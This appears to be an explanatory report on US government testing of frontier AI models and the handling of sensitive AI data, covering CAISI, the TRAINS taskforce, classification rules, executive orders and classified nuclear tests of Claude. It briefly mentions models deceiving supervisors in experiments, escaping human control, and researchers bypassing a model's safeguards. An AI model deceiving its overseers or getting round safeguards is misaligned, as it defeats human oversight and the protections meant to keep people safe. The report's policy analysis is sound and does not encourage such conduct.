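# National-security handling of frontier AI data by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

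## What is CAISI, and what does it mean to classify AI data?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small US government office that tests the most capable AI models, often before their public release. It measures how much a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological or chemical weapon, and compares American models with foreign ones. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that maintains the country's measurement standards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Since October 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The older abbreviation is still common.

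CAISI has few resources for this job. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). As of November 2026 it had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

Most of CAISI's work depends on the developers, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to have agreements with NIST. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. In its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

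### What CAISI cannot do

CAISI cannot make a company submit a model. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, describes its agreements with developers as voluntary. If a company declines to sign one, CAISI cannot fine it or order it to sign. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, created a separate arrangement for models with advanced cyber abilities, which is also voluntary. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says it may not be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A major developer might therefore choose not to take part, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the possible gaps in the order's coverage.

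CAISI's testing agreements are described as voluntary, but developers negotiate them knowing that the Commerce Department has stronger powers than CAISI does. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic shut off two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government told it by letter to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic called it an "export controls directive", which is a different instrument from a testing agreement.

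Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describing the licensing scheme in one Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, as in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. This is a journalistic judgment about how the pressure works in practice, and the arrangement remains legally voluntary. They also count three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

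CAISI's own position is also fairly insecure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the office in its present form, and another secretary could reorganize it. Under bill text from the House Science Committee (2026), Congress would instead direct the secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST.

### The other agencies

Several agencies with more power or more secrets than CAISI also take part in this work. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber abilities pass a threshold set through a classified testing process. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. Scientists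 at the laboratories can recognize dangerous answers about nuclear material that a software engineer could not. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps hospitals, banks and utilities protect theirs.

All of these have experts on the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. Ten of the national laboratories were among its first members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

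The most relevant White House officials are Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. How much control they have over CAISI is uncertain. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage CAISI around April 2026, and that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to them. The Associated Press heard a similar account from two former officials. Both stories rely on unnamed sources.

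There is also the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force began work in October 2026 and told AI companies to report incidents.

### What the data are

Frontier AI data are non-public information about frontier models. Some kinds can do far more harm than others if leaked.

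The simplest kind is access to the model, which means being able to send it requests and read the answers. A CAISI tester might log in to an unreleased model and ask it to find flaws in widely used software. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would like the same login so they could find the flaws before anyone had repaired them. A rival company might want it to train its own model on the answers. The developer can limit the damage by closing a stolen account, but it cannot take back what the thief has already learned.

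Losing a model's weights is much more serious. Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and together they are the model. Whoever steals them from a company's servers gets the result of an enormously expensive training run without paying for the training. Foreign governments have the strongest motive to steal weights, and they have the computers to use them. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, monitor its use or cut off abusive users.

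Testers often need models with reduced or removed safeguards, which NIST says developers "frequently" supply. An ordinary model may refuse to discuss nerve agents, and testers learn little from a refusal about what information the model could provide. Anyone whose requests the ordinary model refuses would want one of these versions, including people with no skill at defeating safeguards. The NIST announcement does not specify whether evaluators receive the weights of these versions or only query them on the company's machines, which greatly affects how damaging a theft from the government could be.

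Test results are another kind of sensitive data. One example is the share of attempts in which a model breaks into a simulated company network without human help. An attacker could use that figure to decide which model is worth stealing, and competitors and investors would read it for commercial reasons. The test questions are sensitive too, because a model that has seen them in training will get a score that doesn't reflect its ability. But keeping results secret also withholds them from people with good reasons to read them, such as a hospital deciding how urgently to repair its systems.

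Security details include the list of staff accounts that can access a model's weights, or a prompt that still gets past its refusals. A thief would want these first because they help in getting everything else. They become less valuable once the company changes the accounts or fixes the flaw. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could itself attract malicious actors.

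The last kind is acceleration data, which show how much AI is speeding up AI research inside a company. For example, a company might find that its research teams finish experiments three times as fast with its newest model as without it. It might also measure the share of its research code that AI writes and the share of its computing power that AI agents direct. A competitor could learn from these figures how far behind it is and which methods work. A foreign government could use them to decide whether to race to develop AI itself, steal the technology or negotiate.

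A government would need acceleration data to judge whether AI development is getting ahead of human control, though the data do not directly give anyone a weapon. Outsiders have a partial substitute in tests of public models. For the testing organization METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated such models on abilities that bear on AI research, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These tests cannot capture what a company's staff do with unreleased models. That gap would matter a good deal under the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill of December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It is hard to see how anyone could enforce such a limit without acceleration data.

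### How classification works

Classified information is information that an authorized official has ruled would damage national security if disclosed. The official picks one of three levels according to the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage. These definitions come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. They contain no numerical threshold, so the official has to judge which level fits a model's score on a hacking test.

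A clearance is the government's finding, usually after a background investigation, that a person can be trusted with information up to a given level. To see particular information at that level, the person must also need it for official work, a condition called need-to-know, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. A CISA analyst who works on the power grid therefore has no right to read a classified test of a model's knowledge of viruses, even with a Top Secret clearance.

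These rules can also keep a model's developer from seeing the government's classified findings about it, because the engineers who built the model may not have the necessary clearances. Executive Order 14409 provides for agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to officials.

Classified information must also stay on premises and computer systems that the government has approved for it, so an evaluator cannot take classified results home on a laptop. Anyone who copies a classified figure into a new document has to mark and protect that document too. A single number can therefore restrict an otherwise harmless report until someone writes a version without it. According to its web page, CAISI is responsible for leading "unclassified evaluations", but its agreements of May 2026 also support testing in classified environments.

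### Four things that all look secret

Outsiders can't easily tell classified data from data that are private for other reasons. To see how they differ, suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model breaks into a simulated hospital network in 60 percent of attempts.

While the figure stays inside the company, it is commercially confidential. The company uses contracts and trade-secret law to keep it private because competitors would profit from it. The company can publish the figure whenever it likes.

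If the company gives the figure to CAISI in confidence, the government holds a trade secret, which federal law forbids officials to disclose without authority. The figure becomes controlled unclassified information, the category for unclassified material that a law or policy requires agencies to protect. Officials need a lawful government purpose to see it, but not a clearance, and agencies can store it on their ordinary secured computers. The company can still publish the figure itself.

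CAISI next runs its own test and writes a report that contains no trade secrets. If CAISI never releases it, the report is merely unpublished. No law prohibits its release, so a new director could publish it immediately.

An official with the proper authority might instead rule that the result, together with the list of weaknesses the model exploited, would damage national security if it got out. If the material meets the legal tests, it becomes classified. CAISI is then barred from publishing it until an authorized official declassifies it, even if CAISI's own staff disagree with the ruling.

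Public evidence often doesn't show which of these labels applies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government has not disclosed the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. That does not mean the letter is classified. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, though, the office asked for public comments on a draft guide to testing methods, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so it had not stopped all public communication. A missing test report could be classified, full of trade secrets, or simply unpublished.

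Classifying acceleration data would give them the government's strictest protection against theft and leaks. It would also leave far fewer people able to check whether a company's figures are right, or whether officials who relied on them acted sensibly. It is unclear whether classification would protect the data from misuse or mainly shield companies and officials from accountability.

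## How did US testing of frontier AI become a national-security matter?

In October 2023, President Biden used a law written for national defense to order AI companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. His aims were broader than defense, and the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) begins by listing fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition as dangers of irresponsible AI use, alongside risks to national security. His administration also set up the AI Safety Institute that year, according to a hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026).

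By May 2026 the institute had become CAISI, and it described its tests almost entirely in terms of national security. Part of that change came with the Trump administration, but Biden's officials had already organized much of the testing around security and assigned the classified tests to defense and nuclear agencies.

### A reporting duty under a defense law

The reporting duty covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, general-purpose models that did well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses, presumably because users can get around them.

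At first, developers had to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They had to disclose their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Until NIST issued guidance on such testing, developers had to report results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

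Biden's order based its testing and reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand reports and inspect records to check that American industry can support the national defense. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, pointed out that the order relied on a defense law even though concern about societal harms had driven much of it.

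Because of this mismatch, officials writing rules under the Act had to explain why the country's defense needed the information. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, proposed a permanent reporting rule. It gave defense reasons for the rule in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Makers of military equipment would want to build these models into their products, so the government needed to know which companies were developing the models and how reliable they were, because an error in a weapon could kill someone. The government also had to prepare for enemies using the models to develop weapons. The bureau did not give bias as a reason, though it had been prominent in the 2023 order. In the bureau's announcement,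 *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, the official in charge, presented the rule as building on the bureau's long history of surveying the defense industry.

Under the proposal, companies would have reported every quarter on large training runs planned for the next six months. For example, a company planning such a run for September would have had to notify the bureau by April 15. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Officials estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Officials did not propose a specific question about how much AI was speeding up a company's research, but they could have asked one because the draft allowed questions about any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

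The Biden administration also planned to collect frontier AI data largely out of public view. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The Defense Production Act prohibits officials from disclosing such reports unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. This rule makes the reports confidential but does not classify them.

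The proposal never took full effect, although the bureau had already sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, and collected one round of answers. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, as a letter to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. The Commerce Department's spring 2025 agenda still listed the proposed rule at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). No final rule appears to have followed, and it is unclear whether the department ever formally withdrew the proposal.

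### The October 2024 memorandum

A year after the order, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) distinguished more clearly between unclassified and classified testing. It put the AI Safety Institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified safety testing of frontier models before release, and made the institute the developers' main point of contact in government. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer.

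The institute's tests were to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", roughly what a model can do without human direction. Where appropriate, they were also to address privacy, discrimination, freedom of expression and other rights. The Energy Department was to handle nuclear risk.

Within 180 days, the institute was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. Its testers would check whether the models could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

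This phrase comes close to the subject of acceleration data but is narrower, because "such capabilities" refers to the dangerous abilities listed earlier in the sentence. A tester might therefore check whether a model could train a second model to write malware. A model that only doubled the speed of a company's ordinary research would not obviously qualify, although the institute could add other risks that it identified. The phrase is also about what a model can do, which an outside evaluator can test. It gave the institute no right to a company's records of how its researchers use AI.

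Biden assigned the classified tests to agencies that already held the relevant secrets. The NSA, acting through its AI Security Center, had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far models could worsen cyber threats. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, was to seek the same kind of capability for nuclear and radiological risks. Its tests could use restricted data, the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons and nuclear material. Such tests are run in secret because an evaluator can't mark a model's answer about bomb design without knowing the right answer, which is classified.

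The Energy Department was to finish its first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model. It would test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out more of its knowledge. Testing after further training matters because someone who stole the weights could train the model further too.

For chemical and biological risks, the institute would run unclassified tests, while several agencies drew up a plan for classified ones. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons.

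Despite this secrecy, the small civilian institute remained central to the testing. Agencies that tested AI systems had to share their results with it within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute was to report to the president at least once a year, through the national security adviser, but Biden did not require a public version.

The memorandum's scope was unusually wide for a security document. Divyansh Kaushik, a consultant on technology and national security, told FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, that it took "a very, very broad view of national security". The same testing program could therefore cover discrimination and free expression as well as nerve agents.

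### Is the memorandum still in force?

The memorandum is no longer in force, but it lasted much longer than the 2023 order. After Trump won the 2024 election, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, noted that he could rescind the memorandum on his first day, but that national security policy tends to carry over from one administration to the next. Trump left it in place for more than 16 months. Every deadline in its section on testing fell after his inauguration, so his officials had to carry out the work.

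The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on June 5, 2026, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. It mostly concerns how quickly the military and intelligence agencies can adopt AI. Trump did not address it to the Commerce Secretary, and it does not mention CAISI. It directs the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence to produce standard methods for testing national-security AI, "at appropriate classification levels".

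CAISI therefore lost the presidential document that had made it the lead for unclassified testing. Its role now rests mainly on the Commerce Secretary's instructions, the White House AI Action Plan and CAISI's agreements with companies.

### New name, new mission

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025, that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new mission nevertheless focused more narrowly on national security than the old one.

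CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations, act as the industry's main contact in government, and work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. But its evaluations would now focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list no longer included discrimination, system autonomy or models that build other models. CAISI could still test for other risks, because "such as" leaves the list open, but it was no longer instructed to do so.

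Much of CAISI's new mandate concerned foreign AI. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries and to look for backdoors (hidden ways of gaining access or triggering harmful behavior) and signs of "malign foreign influence". Lutnick also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, a diplomatic task that has little to do with testing.

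The statement does not define "demonstrable", but the word most naturally describes a risk that a test can show today. Cyberattacks fit this reading well, because testers can see whether a model breaks into a test network. Loss of human control fits less well, because testers can look for warning signs, such as a model deceiving its supervisors in an experiment, but people can reasonably disagree about what those signs imply for a more capable model in real use.

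The White House took a somewhat more forward-looking view in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the section on government evaluations, which Bullock (2025) welcomed in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, it acknowledged that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Such future risks aren't yet demonstrable, so the plan arguably gave CAISI a broader remit than Lutnick's statement had.

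According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, the plan gave CAISI two main tasks. The first was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, chiefly cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The second was to work with industry so that incident-response teams would have standards and equipment suited to AI. The plan also told NIST and other agencies to make recruiting a priority.

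### Mythos and the May 2026 agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cyber abilities. The company also ran Project Glasswing, an effort to find and repair software vulnerabilities. Attackers can exploit flaws with the same ability that defenders use to find them, so Mythos was a demonstrable risk by the administration's own standard.

The administration had until then placed few restrictions on AI companies. According to CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, the New York Times reported on May 4 that officials were considering more oversight. National-security officials had been pressing policymakers about the dangers of models such as Mythos. Nextgov/FCW reported in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* that it had confirmed the administration was considering an executive order on testing models before release.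 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 four weeks later. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, described the resulting policy as a "more cautious, custodial stance".

On May 5, the day after the New York Times story, NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The timing is only weak evidence that Mythos prompted these too. NIST did not mention Mythos. It said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, both months older than the model. Mythos probably had more to do with the executive order than with the agreements.

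Those earlier partnerships were with OpenAI and Anthropic, so The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* counted five major developers. CIO Dive reported that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk in March and that federal judges backed the decision in April. The government was therefore relying on the cooperation of a company that one of its own departments considered a security risk. The June export directive then restricted access to Mythos even for Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

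The agreements provide for testing before release, further assessment after release, and joint research. The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI already let NIST receive major new models before and after their release, as the Congressional Research Service noted. The new agreements differed mainly in including more companies, supporting testing in classified environments, and having different stated purposes. NIST said they would support information-sharing and voluntary improvements to products, and help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition.

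Industry groups liked the arrangement. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was "the right institutional home" for this work. The AI companies also had a commercial reason to sign. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the agreements gave corporate customers "political insurance", because a supplier out of favor with the government could become a liability for anyone seeking federal contracts.

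### What was in scope at each date

The table compares the risks in four documents. For the 2024 memorandum, it covers the section on testing.

| Risk | October 2023 order | October 2024 memorandum | June 2025 mission statement | May 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and societal harm | Yes | Yes, where appropriate | Not named | Not named |
| Misuse for cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, with classified NSA tests | Yes | Only as "national security" risk |
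| Misuse for biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as "national security" risk |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, as autonomy | Not named | Not named |
| Models that build other models | Self-replication only | Yes, if the new models are dangerous | Not named | Not named |
| Foreign models | Reports on foreigners training models on US cloud services | Not named | Yes | International competition |

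The last column needs some care because the May 2026 announcement is a short summary that lists no risks. Cyber and biological risks are almost certainly in scope, since the agreements reflect Lutnick's directives. It is harder to tell from the outside whether CAISI also tests for loss of control under the agreements.

### Was the turn toward security a good idea?

One argument for focusing the testing on national security is that the results are easier to check. Engineers at a company and at a government agency can run the same hacking test and compare their results, but they would find it harder to agree on whether a model's answer about immigration is biased, because that depends partly on their politics. CAISI is small and companies can refuse to work with it, so it has good reason to concentrate on questions with checkable answers.

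Expertise was another reason. The NSA knows which cyber techniques are dangerous in practice, and the nuclear laboratories know which facts about weapons are secret. A standards agency could not easily build that knowledge itself, and could not lawfully get some of it without classified facilities. Biden's memorandum relied on this argument as much as anything Trump's officials wrote did.

Security work also kept political support when the administration changed. Trump revoked Biden's broad AI order within hours of taking office but kept the security memorandum for more than a year, and his own Action Plan called for government testing of frontier models. An institute still closely associated with work on bias and misinformation might well not have survived 2025. This is speculative, but Lutnick's complaint about "censorship" suggests that his department would have viewed such an institute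 unfavorably.

The main objection is that CAISI's remit became too narrow. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, argued that the new name marked a move away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and toward speed and competitiveness. This overstates the change in CAISI's work as a whole, because CAISI continued to test for cyber and biological misuse. The argument is more persuasive about loss of control and AI-built AI, which were explicit testing subjects in 2024 but were missing from the mission statement in 2025. Acceleration data would be most useful for these risks, and waiting until they are demonstrable could leave the government with little time to respond.

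Dropping bias from the tests leaves out more ordinary harms, such as an AI system unfairly rejecting someone for a job, which a test of the model's knowledge of viruses does not address. Other agencies can enforce laws against discrimination, but unlike CAISI, they may not get to examine frontier models before release.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said that Trump's new memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The criticism concerns how military and intelligence agencies use AI, so it bears only indirectly on CAISI's tests.

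Testing under Biden was less open than critics of the renaming tend to suggest. His officials' reporting rule would have kept companies' answers confidential, and the Congressional Research Service found that the original testing agreements did not provide for public transparency either. But Biden's officials did tell the institute to issue guidance on measuring dangerous abilities and reducing societal harms, and they had it bring together other agencies' test results. Trump's 2026 memorandum gives CAISI no equivalent role. It leaves the standard methods for testing national-security AI to the NSA and the intelligence agencies, which will publish them only "where appropriate".

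## How do TRAINS and classified testing work?

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Its engineers can ask the model for instructions, but they can't check the answers because the correct information is classified. Government weapons scientists could check them, but they don't have a copy of the unreleased model. Giving them one would be a serious risk for the company, and they can't legally share the classified information with its engineers.

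Developers depend on the government more for some weapons than for others. The system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical report published with the model in 2025, describes many tests of biological risk that Anthropic ran itself or with contractors. Anthropic ran no specific tests for chemical weapons and relied partly on analysis by the American and British government institutes. It ran no tests for nuclear risk and left that work to an agency of the Energy Department.

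Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that national-security testing in general is a job for companies and governments together, because some of the necessary expertise exists only in governments and their institutes. Microsoft is a CAISI partner and had little reason to understate that expertise, but the argument is hard to dispute for nuclear weapons.

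The government has brought experts from different agencies together in the TRAINS Taskforce and arranged to test some models in facilities where officials can use classified information.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

NIST announced the taskforce on November 20, 2024, to carry out President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum. The AI Safety Institute chaired the taskforce, and CAISI took over when it replaced the institute.

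The first members came from five departments. They included the institute itself, which is in the Commerce Department, and two members from the Defense Department: the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI. They also included CISA, from Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, from the Department of Health and Human Services.

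The Energy Department brought ten national laboratories into TRAINS, which its copy of the announcement lists as Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design the country's nuclear weapons.

The taskforce covers radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure such as power grids, and conventional military capabilities. NIST added "and more", so members can take up other risks. CAISI's mission statement of June 2025 had a narrower list, which named only cyber, biological and chemical risks. The taskforce's list does not include AI that speeds up AI research.

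TRAINS members are supposed to develop new test methods and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), and to assess risks and run red-team exercises together. Each member contributes its own experts, "technical infrastructure" and other resources. CAISI needs this help because its $10 million a year would not pay for a virology laboratory or a nuclear weapons staff.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory named two representatives to TRAINS: Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja said members could evaluate models before deployment and help determine "what risks, if any," they posed to the public. Hodas expected the work to help decide which safeguards new models need.

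By May 2026 the taskforce also had a role in CAISI's own evaluations. NIST said that evaluators from across government "may participate" in these and "regularly provide feedback" through TRAINS. For example, a biologist at a national laboratory might tell CAISI that an answer that looks dangerous is in standard textbooks, or that one that looks harmless solves a problem that has delayed real weapons programs. NIST did not say whether the feedback also reaches the developer, or what happens when agencies disagree about how dangerous a model is.

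No charter, minutes or reports from the taskforce appear to be public. In its announcements, NIST does not name the agencies that joined after 2024 or indicate how often members meet, how they reach decisions or which models they have tested. The taskforce has no stated power to delay a release or demand a model from a company.

The legal basis for TRAINS has also become less clear. NIST described the group as putting into practice Biden's memorandum, which Trump rescinded in June 2026. CAISI can presumably keep convening the group on the Commerce Secretary's instructions, but it is uncertain what now requires other departments to send representatives.

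On May 11, 2026, Rozen reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department had removed the details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, six days after announcing them.

### A classified evaluation, step by step

Nobody has published a full account of a classified evaluation. NIST and the companies have described some of the steps, and most of the others can be inferred from the rules on classified information.

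Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, and three more companies signed agreements in May 2026. NIST said the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW went further, reporting that the models "will be tested" there. NIST's wording is the safer guide, and it leaves open whether any particular model will undergo a classified test. NIST also did not say how many of CAISI's 40 or more completed evaluations were classified.

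The developer then supplies the model. NIST has confirmed that developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but it has not confirmed how they make them. One possible way is to switch off classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. This does not alter the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains, for example, that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards.

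Developers also build in safeguards by training the model itself to refuse certain requests. Turning off a classifier does not remove these refusals, so the developer has to supply a version without that training. Anthropic calls a version with no safeguards "helpful-only". It gives some outside testers models with the refusal training, models without it, or both.

Testers sometimes need the ordinary version too, because they can't judge a safeguard that the developer has removed. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic published this account of CAISI's opinion on the day the government lifted export controls on the model.

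For a classified test, the model must run on premises and computers that the government has approved. One such test is documented. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic said in November 2024 that the Energy Department's nuclear specialists were testing its Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, and that it believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in one.

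It is fairly safe to infer that testers use such premises because a classified question is still classified after someone types it into a chatbot, so they can't send it over the internet to a company's ordinary servers. By contrast, OpenAI could give its outside, non-government testers "secure access" to early versions of GPT-5. For a classified test, either the weights have to move to a government system or a company has to run the model on its own approved machines. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, which suggests that it used an approved commercial cloud, although it is unclear who controlled the weights.

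The claim that testers hold clearances is also an inference, based on the rules about who may see classified information. The same rules limit the developer's part in the test. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to provide a large allocation of computing power and to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators. Staff without clearances could help set up the model but would presumably have to leave before the classified questions began.

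The record comes close to showing that testers use secret questions for nuclear risks, because Biden's memorandum allowed the Energy Department to use nuclear weapons secrets in its tests. Executive Order 14409 also provides for classified benchmarking of cyber abilities. For other subjects, the use of secret questions is an inference. Testers may not always work from a fixed list, since Axios described the nuclear tests as red-teaming, in which testers typically adapt their approach to the model's answers.

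How officials score classified tests is unknown, but the unclassified tests in the Claude Opus 4 system card suggest some methods. In one, staff at the consulting firm Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons. Outside experts marked the model's answers and compared them with those of novices, people with relevant degrees, and people with relevant doctorates. Anthropic would have been concerned if the model had matched or beaten the people with doctorates on more than 80 percent of the questions. It did better than them on 17 of the 33. Anthropic considered the result unreliable because it depended on human marking. A classified test marked by a few cleared specialists could easily have the same problem.

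Another method is to measure how much the model helps people. Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that 5 would mean significant additional risk, but it still judged the result too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. A classified trial could use the same design, with weapons scientists grading the plans.

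In the last step, the testers tell the developer what they found. For nuclear risks, the government shares only "high-level metrics and guidance", according to Anthropic. Engineers can do little with the news that a model gave some dangerous answers to secret questions. They can learn much more from unclassified work, where testers can describe a flaw exactly enough for them to fix it. CAISI helped find security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and both companies published descriptions of the resulting improvements, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. OpenAI's examples include joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse and end-to-end security tests of its products.

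### The nuclear tests of Claude

The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) found a partial way around this problem. It started testing Anthropic's Claude models months before Biden's memorandum or TRAINS existed. Anthropic has given both February and April 2024 as the start of the partnership. The two sides may have signed an agreement in February and started testing in April.

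NNSA staff tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program that was due to run until February 2025. They tried to find out whether someone could misuse the models to develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not publish the findings, but it told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests.

After a year of tests, NNSA and Anthropic began building a safeguard together, a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign, much as a spam filter sorts email. NNSA had to keep some information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic wrote in a blog post about the project that meeting these requirements was harder than the technical work.

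NNSA used its tests to write a list of signs that someone may be asking about weapons development rather than nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level at which it could share it with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build the classifier.

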